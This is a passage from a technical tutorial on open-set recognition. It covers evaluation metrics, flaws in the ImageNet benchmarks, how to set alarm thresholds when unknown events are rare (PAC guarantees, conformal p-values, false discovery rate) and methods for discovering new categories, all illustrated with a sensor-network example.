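Plotting the first against the second at every threshold gives a curve, and papers usually report the area under it. This area is the chance that a random known input gets the correct class and also scores higher than a random unknown input, so it can't be higher than the accuracy or the AUROC. In the earlier example, the known events scored 9, 7 and 4 and the unknown events scored 5 and 2, which gave an AUROC of 83%. If the classifier mislabels the event that scored 7, only three of the six pairs of known and unknown events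 still count, and the OSCR is 50%.

Vaze and colleagues obtained these results with the maximum logit:

| Test | Known classes | AUROC, easy | AUROC, hard | OSCR, easy | OSCR, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 100 | 88.3% | 79.3% | 79.8% | 73.1% |
| Aircraft | 50 | 90.7% | 82.3% | 86.8% | 79.8% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 78.7% | 72.8% | 67.0% | 63.4% |

On ImageNet the classifier named only 78.8% of the known images correctly, which limits the OSCR however good the rejection is.

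### Known objects in the "unknown" images

The ImageNet splits are seriously flawed because many of their "unknown" images contain objects from known classes. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023, *In or Out?*) checked 400 random images from each of a dozen collections that researchers used as unknowns. Excluding unclear cases, 41.6% of the images from the Semantic Shift Benchmark's hard split and 53.4% of those from its easy split contained an object from a known class. Some classes overlapped by definition. For instance, the "unknown" class rainbow lorikeet falls under the known class lorikeet. Other images happened to include a known object, such as a plate next to a table knife.

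These errors lower the scores of good classifiers. One photograph of a flying fox, an unknown class, had oranges in the background, and oranges were a known class. A strong network recognised the oranges with high confidence, which counted as a failure to reject. ResNet-50 mistook the scene for a squirrel monkey with low confidence, which counted as a correct rejection. When Bitterwolf and colleagues removed such images, the share of unknowns that a network accepted fell by more than half in some cases.

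They also assembled a clean replacement, NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes, and checked every image themselves. Even careful reviewers find it hard to decide whether an image belongs to a known class. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) had annotators examine 2,597 ImageNet photographs that earlier reviewers had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes. The annotators found a known object in 962 of them, confirmed 655 as unknown and could not settle the other 980.

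### Results in 2025 and 2026

Those 655 photographs form a new test. Each had originally carried the label of a known class, like the small fish called a Denison barb that someone had labelled "electric ray". Rozumnyi and colleagues compared it with older tests, using 21 scores. The table gives results for EVA02-L, the most accurate network they trained or fine-tuned on ImageNet, with the detection rate at a false rejection rate of 5%:

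| Unknown images | AUROC | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Plants | 99.8% | 98.8% |
| Cleaned samples from 11 older collections | 97.4% | 87.8% |
| NINCO | 96.7% | 83.1% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, easy | 92.1% | 70.0% |
| Semantic Shift Benchmark, hard | 92.7% | 66.9% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 84.2% | 35.0% |

The 80% detection rate assumed for the sensor network is close to the NINCO result and more than double the Fi-ImageNet-1k result. Neither test shows what to expect from new classes in general. The Fi-ImageNet-1k images are unusually hard, because people had already mistaken each of them for a known class. But all the test results are somewhat optimistic, because each comes from whichever of the 21 scores did best on that test, and an operator would have to choose a score beforehand.

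*COSTARR* (Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues, 2025) came closer to real use by fixing the threshold before the test. The threshold was chosen on one collection of known and unknown images, and overall accuracy was measured on others. On NINCO with Hiera-H, a large recent network, accuracy was 78.8% with the paper's own score, 74.4% with the maximum softmax probability and 72.3% with the maximum logit. The softmax probability beat the maximum logit on NINCO with all five networks, in both accuracy and OSCR, although the maximum logit usually has the higher AUROC. One likely reason is that OSCR does not penalise rejecting a known input that the classifier would have mislabelled, and the softmax probability is often low for such inputs.

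Success on photographs may not carry over to other data. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues tested seven scores, including COSTARR, on the rare seizure types. COSTARR reached an AUROC of 61%. The Mahalanobis distance did best with 66%, but the gaps among the leading scores were no larger than the variation between repeated runs. The classifier was only 55% to 74% accurate, depending on which common type they had hidden.

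On birds, cars and aircraft, recent figures are no higher than those of 2021. *SmoothOperator*, from October 2026, adapts label smoothing to each training example. Its strongest combination with the softmax probability reached an AUROC of 72.6% on the hard birds and 77.9% on the hard aircraft, compared with 79.3% and 82.3% for Vaze and colleagues. These results don't show that the method is worse, because the two groups pretrained their networks differently, and accuracy on known birds was 77% in the newer work and 86% in the older. Such figures are comparable only when the same people have trained every method in the same way.

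### What a good AUROC can hide

On the hard split of the Semantic Shift Benchmark, a method with an AUROC above 92% still missed one unknown in three. In the seizure test, Bakhtiarvand and colleagues also looked at the threshold that let through only 5% of the unknown recordings. At that threshold, even with the best score, the system accepted and correctly named just 19% of the known recordings.

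AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare unknown inputs are. The ImageNet splits contain one unknown image for every known one. With that mix, if a method rejected 80% of unknown inputs and 5% of known ones, 94% of its rejections would be correct. In the sensor network, where one event in 10,000 is unknown, the same rates would make about one rejection in 600 correct. The wildlife paper adds a metric based on precision, the share of rejected inputs that are unknown. That metric depends on the mix, which the tester still chooses.

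The tester also chooses which unknowns to include, since nobody can sample randomly from everything that might turn up. Averages can hide large differences between classes. The detector with the best average on NINCO accepted 98% of Galápagos fur seals, often as sea lions, and 84% of doughnuts, often as bagels. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore recommend publishing the result for every class. They also tested simple artificial images, and a ConvNeXt network with the Mahalanobis distance accepted every plain black, white and grey one, the kind of image a broken or covered camera produces.

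### Classes the network met in pretraining

Pretraining can expose a network to the hidden classes, the same leakage that affected Li and colleagues' comparison of networks. For their bird, car and aircraft tests, Vaze and colleagues pretrained on photographs of places instead of ImageNet, which includes some of the tested classes. In their ImageNet test, one network did not fit the link between accuracy and rejection, and it had been pretrained on categories from the hidden splits.

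EVA02-L has the same advantage because it was trained with the labels of ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which both splits come. The rise in AUROC on the hard split, from 72.8% in 2021 to 92.7% in 2026, therefore reflects earlier exposure to the "unknown" classes as well as better networks and scoring methods.

It is unclear how much seeing the unknown classes during pretraining helps a model reject them. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet-21K generally improved rejection, but not noticeably more for unknown classes that also occur in ImageNet-21K. This suggests that richer features matter more than exposure to the particular class.

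The question is harder to avoid with vision-language models such as CLIP, which learn from images and captions collected on the internet. In *Open Horizons*, Bhatti, Karakay and colleagues (2025) found that CLIP separated known from unknown CIFAR-10 classes best among the networks they compared. But those classes are common objects such as cats and airplanes, which must have appeared many times in CLIP's training data. Vision-language models classify an image by comparing it with a list of names, so *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (2024) defines an unknown object as one whose name is missing from the list. Its procedure tests every image twice, first with all the names and then without the names of the objects in the image.

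Rozumnyi and colleagues measured how much rejection depends on the class names a model is given. Besides the names of the known classes, they gave the models a list of things outside those classes, and rejected images that matched this second list better. When a language model wrote the second list by naming close relatives of each known class, the best vision-language model detected 49% of the Fi-ImageNet-1k images at a false rejection rate of 5%. It detected 94% when given the true names of the hidden classes, which shows that it could tell the classes apart but needed their names to do so.

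"Unknown" can thus mean missing from the system's list or missing from everything the network has learned from. Tests with pretrained networks mostly measure how well a method rejects the first kind. That may be enough for a camera watching for drones, which appear in many internet photographs, but it is weak evidence of how the method would handle a vibration pattern that nobody has recorded. Bakhtiarvand and colleagues help readers judge the overlap by reporting that 30 of their 206 patients also appeared in the pretraining data, including one of the 17 with a rare seizure type, and that the pretraining used no seizure labels.

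### Reading a reported result

These questions help in judging a published figure:

- How closely do the unknown classes resemble the known ones, and what is the result for the worst class?
- Did anyone check the unknown images for known objects?
- Do the known and unknown inputs differ in source, such as site, camera or patient?
- Did the plain baseline get the same training and pretraining as the new method, and how accurate are both on the known classes?
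- Could the network have met the unknown classes in pretraining?
- Did the testers fix the threshold and other settings without using the test's unknown classes, and what are the detection and false rejection rates there?
- Did the method train on the test inputs themselves? Sun and Dong call such methods transductive, and they need a collection of inputs before they can reject any.
- Is an improvement in points or in per cent, and is it larger than the variation between runs? The largest gain in *SmoothOperator*, 4.7%, is a rise in OSCR from 64.5% to 67.5%, or three points.

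## Setting the alarm threshold when the unknown is rare

Benchmark testers can measure both how often a system rejects known events and how often it misses unknown ones, because they held out the unknown classes themselves. The operators of a working system have no labelled examples of unknown events, so they can measure only the false rejections. Suppose the system's score rises as an event becomes less familiar, and the system rejects every event that scores above a threshold $\tau$. The operators can set the false rejection rate by scoring a few thousand labelled known events and choosing $\tau$ so that 5% of them score above it, but they can't set the share of missed unknown events in the same way.

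Thomas Dietterich's group at Oregon State University has worked on this gap since 2018. In *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (2022), Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues describe the open category problem as detecting inputs from unknown classes while the classifier is in use. They note that earlier research controlled only false alarms, and they instead look for a threshold that limits missed unknowns, which they consider much more relevant where safety is at stake.

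### What a 5% false rejection rate means in practice

A false rejection rate that sounds low can still bury the operators in alarms. At 5%, the sensor network wrongly rejects about 500 known events a day and correctly rejects an average of 0.8 unknown ones. If $\alpha$ is the fraction of events that are unknown, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false rejection rate, the share of rejections that are genuine is

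$$\frac{\alpha d}{\alpha d + (1-\alpha) f} = \frac{0.00008}{0.00008 + 0.05} \approx 0.16\%$$

At three minutes per alarm, an analyst would need 25 hours to check one day's alarms. Almost all the rejected events would be ordinary cars, trucks, animals or people.

A better detection rate hardly helps. Catching every unknown event would raise the genuine share from 0.16% to 0.20%. The false rejection rate matters far more:

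| False rejection rate | False rejections per day | Genuine share of rejections |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 500 | 0.16% |
| 1% | 100 | 0.8% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 7.4% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 44% |

The table is too optimistic because it holds the detection rate at 80% in every row, although raising $\tau$ also causes the system to miss more unknown events. Operators can measure a drop from 500 false alarms a day to ten using known events, but they can't determine from those events alone how many more drones they now miss.

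### Recovering the unknown scores by subtraction

In 2018, Liu and colleagues proposed a way to estimate the missed share from two samples. The clean sample contains only known classes. The mixture sample is unlabelled and contains a fraction $\alpha$ of unknowns, as a recording of ordinary traffic would. The user must supply $\alpha$ but doesn't have to identify which inputs in the mixture are unknown.

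Let $F_0(x)$ be the share of known inputs that score $x$ or less, $F_a(x)$ the same share for unknown inputs, and $F_m(x)$ the share for the mixture. The mixture consists of the other two groups in fixed proportions, so

$$F_m(x) = (1-\alpha)F_0(x) + \alpha F_a(x)$$

The two samples give estimates of $F_m$ and $F_0$. Solving for the remaining term gives an estimate of the unknown inputs' scores:

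$$\hat F_a(x) = \hat F_0(x) + \frac{\hat F_m(x) - \hat F_0(x)}{\alpha}$$

The method computes $\hat F_a$ at every score that occurs in either sample and returns the highest threshold at which $\hat F_a$ is no more than a chosen share $q$. A higher threshold means fewer false rejections, so this threshold gives the fewest false rejections among those that appear to catch at least $1-q$ of the unknowns.

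Suppose 10% of the mixture is unknown, and at some threshold, 95% of the clean inputs and 86% of the mixture score at or below it. Known inputs at or below the threshold should make up $0.9 \times 95\% = 85.5\%$ of the mixture, which leaves 0.5 percentage points for unknown inputs. Since unknowns are 10% of the mixture, the threshold misses 5% of them and detects 95%.

This estimate is sensitive to sampling error. If chance had put 87% of the mixture sample below the threshold instead of 86%, the estimated share of missed unknowns would have been 15%. At 85% it would have been −5%, which is impossible. Dividing by $\alpha$ multiplies every sampling error by ten here, and by 10,000 in the sensor network. Liu and colleagues tried forcing the estimated curve to rise steadily from 0 to 1, as a valid curve must, but this didn't improve the results. In simulations with 1% unknowns, the constraint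 raised the false rejection rate to around 50%.

### How much data the guarantee needs

The method comes with a guarantee of the type called "probably approximately correct", or PAC. The number $n$ of independent inputs in each sample must satisfy

$$n > \frac{C}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{2}{\alpha}-1\right)^2, \qquad C = \frac{\ln 2 - \ln\left(1-\sqrt{1-\delta}\right)}{2}$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the threshold then detects at least a fraction $1-q-\varepsilon$ of future unknowns. The margin $\varepsilon$ allows for sampling error. For example, to guarantee a detection rate of 80% at this confidence level with a margin of five percentage points, the operators would set $q$ to 15%.

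For a margin of five points ($\varepsilon = 0.05$) and 95% confidence ($\delta = 0.05$), $C$ is 2.18 and $C/\varepsilon^2$ is about 874. Multiplying this by the factor that depends on $\alpha$ gives the sample size:

| Fraction unknown ($\alpha$) | Factor $(2/\alpha-1)^2$ | Inputs needed in each sample | Unknowns in the mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 361 | 315,000 | 31,500 |
| 0.01 | 39,601 | 34.6 million | 346,000 |
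| 0.0001 | 400 million | 350 billion | 35 million |

At 10,000 events a day, the sensor network in the last row would take about 96,000 years to record the mixture sample, and the clean sample would have to be just as large.

These numbers follow from the proof, which uses an inequality that limits how far a curve estimated from a sample can differ from the true one. Errors in $\hat F_m$ and $\hat F_0$ can add up, and dividing by $\alpha$ magnifies their sum, so each curve must be accurate to within $\varepsilon\alpha/(2-\alpha)$. For the sensor network, that is 0.00025 of a percentage point. Labels would remove the problem, because by the same inequality, about 740 randomly drawn, labelled unknown inputs would be enough to estimate their score curve to within five percentage points. The sensor network records that many unknown events in two years, but nobody knows which events they are.

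The theorem requires more data than the method needs in practice. Liu and colleagues measured the gap with simulated data, in which unknown points differed from known ones in three or four of nine dimensions. With 1% unknowns, the method used 10,000 inputs per sample to reach a level of performance for which the theorem would require 9.3 million, 930 times as many. With 10% unknowns, the ratio was 86. But even if the sensor network needed only a thousandth of the theoretical figure, recording the mixture would take 96 years.

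A threshold set from too little data is unreliable and tends to err in the dangerous direction, missing more unknowns than the target allows. In the same simulations, with a detection target of 95% and 1% unknowns, the average detection rate was 92% for samples of 10,000. It fell to 71% for samples of 100, in which the mixture contains one unknown on average.

When the operators have a fixed total budget, the best split is close to half clean and half mixture if $\alpha$ is small, and includes more mixture if $\alpha$ is large. A mixture with a higher fraction of unknowns can also help, because the resulting threshold remains valid on traffic with a different $\alpha$. This works only if the enrichment leaves both score distributions unchanged. Recording only at night might triple the fraction of drones, but night traffic also contains a different mix of animals and trucks.

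### Results on real data

The guarantee covers only the detection rate. A poor score still meets the target, but at a threshold so low that the system rejects most known inputs as well. Liu and colleagues tested this on six standard tabular datasets and two image datasets, hiding some classes from each. Except on Tiny ImageNet, where they used the maximum softmax probability, the score came from Isolation Forest, an anomaly detector that measures how few random splits separate a point from the rest. These are the averages with 10% unknowns and a target detection rate of 95%. In the last column, the method was told that 10.8% were unknown:

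| Dataset | Inputs per sample | Detection rate | False rejection rate | False rejection rate, $\alpha$ overstated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuttle | 8,777 | 95.2% | 0.2% | 17.4% |
| Page blocks | 1,112 | 90.5% | 18.8% | 25.4% |
| Optical digits | 1,492 | 90.8% | 23.1% | 29.6% |
| Letters | 802 | 89.8% | 23.6% | 30.5% |
| MNIST digits | 10,000 | 93.6% | 34.0% | 42.7% |
| Landsat | 1,600 | 90.2% | 34.8% | 42.6% |
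| Tiny ImageNet | 5,263 | 91.2% | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| Forest cover types | 10,000 | 91.9% | 79.0% | 81.6% |

Detection rates came within about five percentage points of the target in every test, although the samples were far smaller than the theorem requires. False rejection rates on the tabular datasets, across all the fractions of unknowns tested, ranged from 0.06% on Shuttle to 85.05% on forest cover types, where the system rejected known inputs almost as often as unknown ones. Liu and colleagues attribute that last result to Isolation Forest, because scores from a classifier trained to distinguish the clean sample from the mixture worked better on the same data.

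The last column shows the harm a small error in $\alpha$ can do. On Shuttle, overestimating it by 0.8 points raised the false rejection rate from 0.2% to 17.4% and the detection rate from 95.2% to 99.8%. In one case from the 2018 experiments, which used differently sized samples, an overestimate of one point or less raised the false rejection rate by 33.6 points.

### Why data alone cannot reveal the fraction of unknowns

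The two samples cannot determine $\alpha$, because more than one value always fits. If the true fraction is 10%, the same mixture could also contain 20% unknowns, half of which score exactly like known inputs. Both cases give the same $F_0$ and $F_m$, so no amount of data can separate them. Every input in the mixture could even be unknown. The data can only determine the smallest fraction that fits, which equals the true one if unknown inputs are sufficiently distinct from known ones. An unknown class that closely resembles trucks would break that condition.

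Liu and colleagues compared nine estimators of this smallest fraction on simulated data, then used five of them to set thresholds on the tabular datasets. With enough data, most estimators came close to the true value. They recommend computing three estimates and checking whether they agree. The tests used fractions of 10%, 20% and 40%, so they are weak evidence of how well the estimators work at one in 10,000.

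A safe upper limit on $\alpha$ preserves the detection guarantee, provided that unknown inputs tend to score higher than known ones. An expert has to supply this limit, because no method can derive a useful one from the samples without further assumptions. When unknowns are rare, a limit that is too high also causes many false alarms. Suppose the sensor network's operators assume two unknown events a day when there is only one. In effect, they count one ordinary event a day as unknown, and the method must reject 80% of the combined group. Rejecting every real unknown accounts for only 50 of those 80 percentage points, so the method must also reject at least 60% of ordinary events to make up the other 30. If the operators assume ten unknown events a day, the figure is at least 78%. These minimums hold even with unlimited data and a score that perfectly separates known from unknown inputs.

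Underestimating $\alpha$ has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with 10% unknowns, entering 9% for $\alpha$ would change the estimated share of missed unknowns from 5% to −5%. The method would allow a higher threshold, and the system would miss more unknowns than intended.

### Future unknowns that differ from past ones

The guarantee also assumes that future unknowns come from the same distribution as those in the mixture sample. Suppose last year's unknown events were rockslides and excavators, and the threshold caught 95% of them. If this year's are drones, which score closer to trucks, the theorem does not guarantee that the same threshold will catch any particular share of them.

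Liu and colleagues consider the assumption reasonable for insect surveys, where the unlisted species in a stream change slowly, but not for adversarial settings. An attacker who learns what triggers an alarm can switch to something that doesn't. In *Advances in Anomaly Detection*, Dietterich, Fern and colleagues (2020) call this the "well-defined anomaly distribution" assumption and say it is risky when there is an adversary, when anomalies have a wide variety of causes, or when users' idea of an anomaly changes over time. A network that monitors for new threats could face all three at once.

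For rare anomalies, at 1% of the data or less, one recommendation is to look for outliers without modelling the anomalies. This requires no assumption about the anomalies' distribution, but it doesn't guarantee a detection rate. It fails when the anomalies aren't outliers, for instance because they overlap with normal data or form a tight cluster. It also fails when normal data include many extreme values.

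### Conformal p-values

The most developed way to set a threshold from known data alone uses conformal p-values, which turn any score into a statement about false rejections. The operators set aside $n$ known events that played no part in training, called the calibration set. For a new event with unfamiliarity score $s$, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\text{calibration events scoring at least } s\}}{n+1}$$

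If 29 of 999 calibration events score at least as high as the new one, its p-value $p$ is 30/1,000, or 3%. The system rejects events with a p-value of 5% or less. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, set out the guarantee that a new known event has at most a 5% chance of rejection, whatever scoring function is used and however small the calibration set. The guarantee requires the new known event and the calibration events to be exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information.

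This guarantee limits false alarms on known inputs, whereas the guarantee in the open category problem limits missed unknowns. Random scores could still meet a 5% false-alarm limit, but they would detect only 5% of unknowns.

The 5% is also an average over all the calibration sets the operators might have drawn, but they have only one. With 999 calibration events, a particular network's false rejection rate will usually lie between 3.7% and 6.4%, and it stays the same for as long as the operators keep that calibration set. Bates and colleagues therefore construct more cautious p-values that are valid for, say, 90% of calibration sets, though these lower the detection rate.

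Sharing one calibration set among many events also makes their p-values dependent. This matters if an operator combines a day's p-values into a single test of whether the day contained any unknown event, because Fisher's method, the classic way to do this, assumes independence. Bates and colleagues show that when there are three times as many new events as calibration events, a test meant to give a false alarm on 5% of days will, in large samples, do so on 20.5%.

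None of this changes the base rate. Hennhöfer, Kirsch and Preisach (2026), in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python*, argue that operators of large systems should care less about the error rate per event than about the fraction of alerts that turn out to be false. Statisticians call the expected value of that fraction the false discovery rate. The usual way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the p-values of $m$ events from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

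$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,t$$

where $t$ is the highest acceptable false discovery rate. It then flags the $k$ events with the smallest p-values. Bates and colleagues proved that this works with conformal p-values despite their dependence, and *Conformal Novelty Detection via Data-enhanced Localization* (2026) still takes it as the standard procedure. In a demonstration on the Shuttle data, with 1,000 calibration points and a target of 20%, Hennhöfer and colleagues obtained a false discovery rate of 18% while detecting 99% of the anomalies.

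A single unknown among 10,000 events is much harder to flag. With a target false discovery rate of 10%, a lone alarm requires a p-value of at most $0.1/10{,}000$, or 0.00001. The smallest possible p-value with $n$ calibration events is $1/(n+1)$, so the calibration set must contain at least 99,999 events, and at that size the drone must look stranger than all of them. A detection rate of 80% at a false rejection rate of 5% means only that four in five unknown events look stranger than 95% of known ones. The system will therefore probably raise no alarms on most days and still meet its target, because a day without alarms counts as having no false discoveries.

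The calibration set must also contain no unknowns. Ten days of unfiltered traffic would supply 100,000 events, about ten of them unknown. If eight of the unknowns scored as high as the new drone, its p-value would be about 0.00009, nine times too large. Somebody would have to find and remove the unknowns before calibration, even though the system is meant to find them.

Another drawback for a warning system is that the procedure needs a whole batch of events before it can flag any. Versions that decide event by event exist, but Hennhöfer and colleagues note that they are more conservative. The false discovery rate is also only an average, so a rate of 10% could mean that every alarm is genuine on nine days and false on the tenth. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) addresses this by bounding the actual share of false alarms instead of its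 expected value.

### Using time, place and changing conditions

If unknown events cluster, a method can require less evidence to raise an alarm where they are most likely. Sun, Sun and Zhao (2026), in *Structure-Adaptive Conformal Inference for Large-Scale Out-of-Distribution Testing*, give the example of cyberattacks that concentrate in certain working hours. Their method divides each p-value by a weight that is larger at times or places with more apparent outliers. Weighting invalidates the p-values' guarantee, so the method pairs each new event with a spare known event, gives both the same weight, and uses the known events to estimate how many alarms are false.

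This method suits bursts of unknown events better than single ones. It estimates the share of alarms that are false by dividing a number that is at least one by the number of alarms. With a target of 10%, it must therefore flag at least ten events at once or none. One drone a day would go unreported unless the operators pooled several weeks of data, while an attack that produced 50 similar events in an hour could stand out clearly.

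The 5% guarantee also fails when conditions change. After the first hard frost, for example, trucks no longer resemble the calibration events. One remedy gives more weight to calibration events recorded in similar conditions, but *Between Resolution Collapse and Variance Inflation* (Hennhöfer and Preisach, 2026) shows that this can leave too few events to produce small p-values. If only 500 of 100,000 calibration events come from frozen ground and they carry nearly all the weight, the smallest possible p-value is about 1/501, which is 200 times too large to flag a lone event. Adding random noise to the p-values allows smaller ones but may hide a real anomaly by chance. The paper's own method fits a smooth curve to the calibration scores and reads the p-value from its tail. It found anomalies where the standard weighted method found none, but it loses the exact guarantee, and for one event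 in 10,000 the p-value depends on a part of the curve with almost no data.

### New classes from the same source

Xie, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification*, instead assume that unknown classes are rare members of the same population as the known ones, just as an ecologist's next specimen may belong to a species not yet in the collection. Their method returns a set of possible labels for each input and adds a "joker", which stands for any unseen class, when a test can't rule out an unseen class. The test is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which estimates the chance that the next specimen belongs to a new species as the share of specimens whose species has appeared exactly once.

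The method guarantees that the returned set contains the right answer for, say, 90% of inputs. This is valuable when new classes are common. In one of the paper's examples, the chance of a new class is 50%, so a standard method that lists only known labels can be right at most half the time. But when one event in 10,000 is unknown, leaving out the joker, the label that stands for a new class, lowers coverage by at most 0.01 percentage points, so a system could meet the 90% target and still miss every unknown event.

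### Thresholds from expected cost

Operators can also start from what each error costs. Let $c_F$ be the cost of a false rejection and $c_M$ the cost of a missed unknown. Rejecting an event is worthwhile when the expected cost of accepting it is higher, which happens when

$$\frac{P(\text{score} \mid \text{unknown})}{P(\text{score} \mid \text{known})} > \frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\cdot\frac{c_F}{c_M}$$

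In the sensor network, known events outnumber unknown ones 9,999 to 1. If missing a drone is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the system should reject an event only if its score is at least ten times as likely for an unknown event as for a known one.

The same reasoning shows whether a threshold is worth using. At a false rejection rate of 5%, the sensor network raises 500 false alarms and prevents 0.8 misses a day. This is better than having no alarm only if a miss does more than 625 times as much harm as a false alarm. Missing a drone over a military base may well do that much harm. The ratio is harder to state for missile warning, where a false alarm can itself lead to disaster.

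*Mixed-Prior Decision Risk for Calibrated Uncertainty Estimation in Open-Set Recognition* (Erlygin, Proskura and Zaytsev, 2026) applies this approach to systems that identify faces, voices and texts. Its method is a version of Chow's rule, which rejects an input when the risk of the best available answer exceeds the penalty for rejecting. The method starts with an assumed probability that an input is unknown, updates it using the input's embedding, and computes separate risks for accepting an unknown input, rejecting a known one and naming the wrong known class. A fourth term flags rejections that may be due to a poor recording of a known class. The weighted sum of these terms ranks the system's decisions by how doubtful they are, without changing them, so that a person can review the most doubtful ones. On nine image, audio and text benchmarks, the method was best or tied for best in most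 comparisons.

The cost approach makes the operators' priorities explicit, but it doesn't solve the problem of missing labels. The left side of the rule requires the distribution of unknown scores. Erlygin and colleagues assume that unknown identities are spread evenly over the embedding space, an assumption that is least accurate for new classes that resemble known ones. They also tune the weights to get the best ranking on validation data, although the weights can be read as relative costs. Tuning the weight for accepted unknowns requires examples of unknowns.

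For the sensor network, a workable compromise is to set the threshold by the number of alarms the staff can check. Twenty a day would mean a false rejection rate of 0.2%. The operators could then fly their own drones past the sensors in varied conditions and count the rejections. A few hundred flights would be enough to estimate the detection rate for similar drones to within about five percentage points, but the estimate would not cover unanticipated threats.

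## Grouping unlabelled inputs into candidate classes

At 20 alarms a day, the sensor network collects 600 rejected events a month, of which at most about 30 belong to unknown classes. A discovery method sorts such events into candidate classes, groups that no one has confirmed yet.

### One collection, several valid groupings

Clustering algorithms group embeddings that lie close together. K-means, for example, starts with $K$ centres, assigns every embedding to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its members, and repeats the last two steps until nothing changes. The resulting groups depend on which differences between inputs the embedding makes large. *AutoNovel* (Han, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) calls clustering without labels ill-posed because vehicle recordings, for example, could be grouped by weight, speed or purpose.

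*No Representation Rules Them All in Category Discovery* (Vaze, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2023) introduced a dataset called Clevr-4 to measure the problem. Each computer-generated image shows one to ten objects with the same shape, texture and colour. These three attributes and the number of objects each have ten possible values, drawn independently, so knowing the objects' colour doesn't help predict their shape. The 8,400 images therefore have four correct groupings, each into ten classes.

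In one study, researchers ran k-means on embeddings from ten pretrained networks, using images that could be grouped in four ways, including by shape and by colour. They measured clustering accuracy, which is the share of images in the right class after the best one-to-one matching of groups to classes. DINOv2 embeddings gave 98.1% accuracy for shape but only 11.6% for colour, about the same as guessing, while MAE embeddings gave 13.5% for shape and 64.7% for colour. A better network can't solve this, because k-means returns a single grouping, which can match only one of the four. The labelled known classes are needed to identify which grouping the user wants.

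### AutoNovel's pairwise labels

AutoNovel assumes that every unlabelled input belongs to a new class and that the user knows the number of new classes. Its training has three stages.

In the first stage, the network learns without labels by predicting whether each of the photographs, all of which are used, has been turned by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. Han and colleagues begin this way because an embedding trained on labels from the start fits the known classes too closely. In the second stage, they freeze the early layers and train the last ones, together with an ordinary classifier, on the labelled data.

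The third stage labels pairs of unlabelled inputs. For each input, AutoNovel finds the positions of the five largest values in the embedding. The pair label $s_{ij}$ is 1 if two inputs have the same five positions, in any order, and 0 otherwise. For example, two inputs whose largest values are at positions 3, 8, 20, 41 and 77 match even if the values themselves differ, but they don't match if one input has position 90 in place of 77. Comparing only these positions leaves out the many small values in an embedding, which are mostly noise.

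These pair labels train a second output layer, which gives each unlabelled input a list of probabilities $q_i$ over the new groups. The product $q_i \cdot q_j$ is high when both inputs probably belong to the same group. The loss for one pair is

$$L_{\text{pair}} = -\,s_{ij}\ln(q_i\cdot q_j) - (1-s_{ij})\ln(1-q_i\cdot q_j)$$

Suppose there are two groups, and two events have probabilities of (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2). The product is 0.74. The loss is 0.30 if the pair label is 1 but 1.35 if it is 0, so in the second case training pushes the two events apart more strongly. The full loss, averaged over the data, is

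$$L = L_{\text{class}} + L_{\text{pair}} + \omega L_{\text{consistency}}$$

$L_{\text{class}}$ is the usual classification loss on the labelled data, which keeps the network accurate on the known classes. $L_{\text{consistency}}$ penalises different outputs for an image and an altered copy of it. This stabilises training, because the pair labels change whenever the embedding does. The weight $\omega$ grows during training. After training, the network assigns each unlabelled input to its most probable group.

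With five known and five new CIFAR-10 classes, AutoNovel reached 90.4% accuracy on the new ones, compared with 72.5% for k-means on the second-stage embeddings. Removing the consistency term lowered accuracy to 82.6%, and removing the classification loss lowered it to 84.7%. Accuracy fell to 26.2% without the pair loss, but that is little evidence of the quality of the pair labels, because nothing else trains the new output layer to tell groups apart. The rotation stage added one percentage point on CIFAR-10 and 22 on photographs of house numbers.

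### Contrastive training and k-means with fixed labels

Most of the sensor network's rejected events are known events, so AutoNovel's main assumption fails there. Vaze and colleagues adapted AutoNovel to collections that mix known and new classes in their 2022 paper on generalized category discovery. On bird photographs, it placed 51.6% of images from known species correctly but only 24.2% of those from new species. They suspected that the trained output layer caused this gap, because it receives correct labels for the known classes and unreliable ones for the new classes. Their own method, now the standard baseline, has no such layer.

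The baseline starts with DINO, a network pretrained on ImageNet without labels, and adjusts its last block using two contrastive losses. A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of matching inputs together and pushes all others apart. In the first loss, the match for an input $z_i$ is an altered copy of the same input, $z_i'$:

$$L_{\text{self}} = -\ln\frac{e^{\,z_i\cdot z_i'/\tau}}{\sum_{n\ne i} e^{\,z_i\cdot z_n/\tau}}$$

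The sum runs over the other inputs in the training batch. The temperature $\tau$ determines how strongly the closest competitors dominate it. The second loss, $L_{\text{label}}$, has the same form but applies only to labelled inputs, and the matches are other inputs with the same label. The total is

$$L = (1-\lambda)L_{\text{self}} + \lambda L_{\text{label}}, \qquad \lambda = 0.35$$

The second loss uses the labels to determine which differences matter. If a slow truck and a fast truck count as a match, training reduces the effect of speed on the embedding, probably for drones as well.

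A modified k-means then forms the groups:

1. Place one centre at the mean of each known class's labelled examples.
2. Choose starting centres for the new groups from the unlabelled embeddings, favouring points far from the existing centres.
3. Assign each unlabelled input to its nearest centre, known or new, but keep every labelled input in its own class.
4. Move each centre to the mean of its members, then repeat steps 3 and 4 until nothing changes.

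Suppose an embedding is a single number, labelled trucks lie at 4, 5 and 6, and a new centre starts at 12. Three unlabelled inputs lie at 7, 11 and 13. The input at 7 joins the trucks, and the other two form the new group. The truck centre moves from 5 to 5.5, and the new centre stays at 12.

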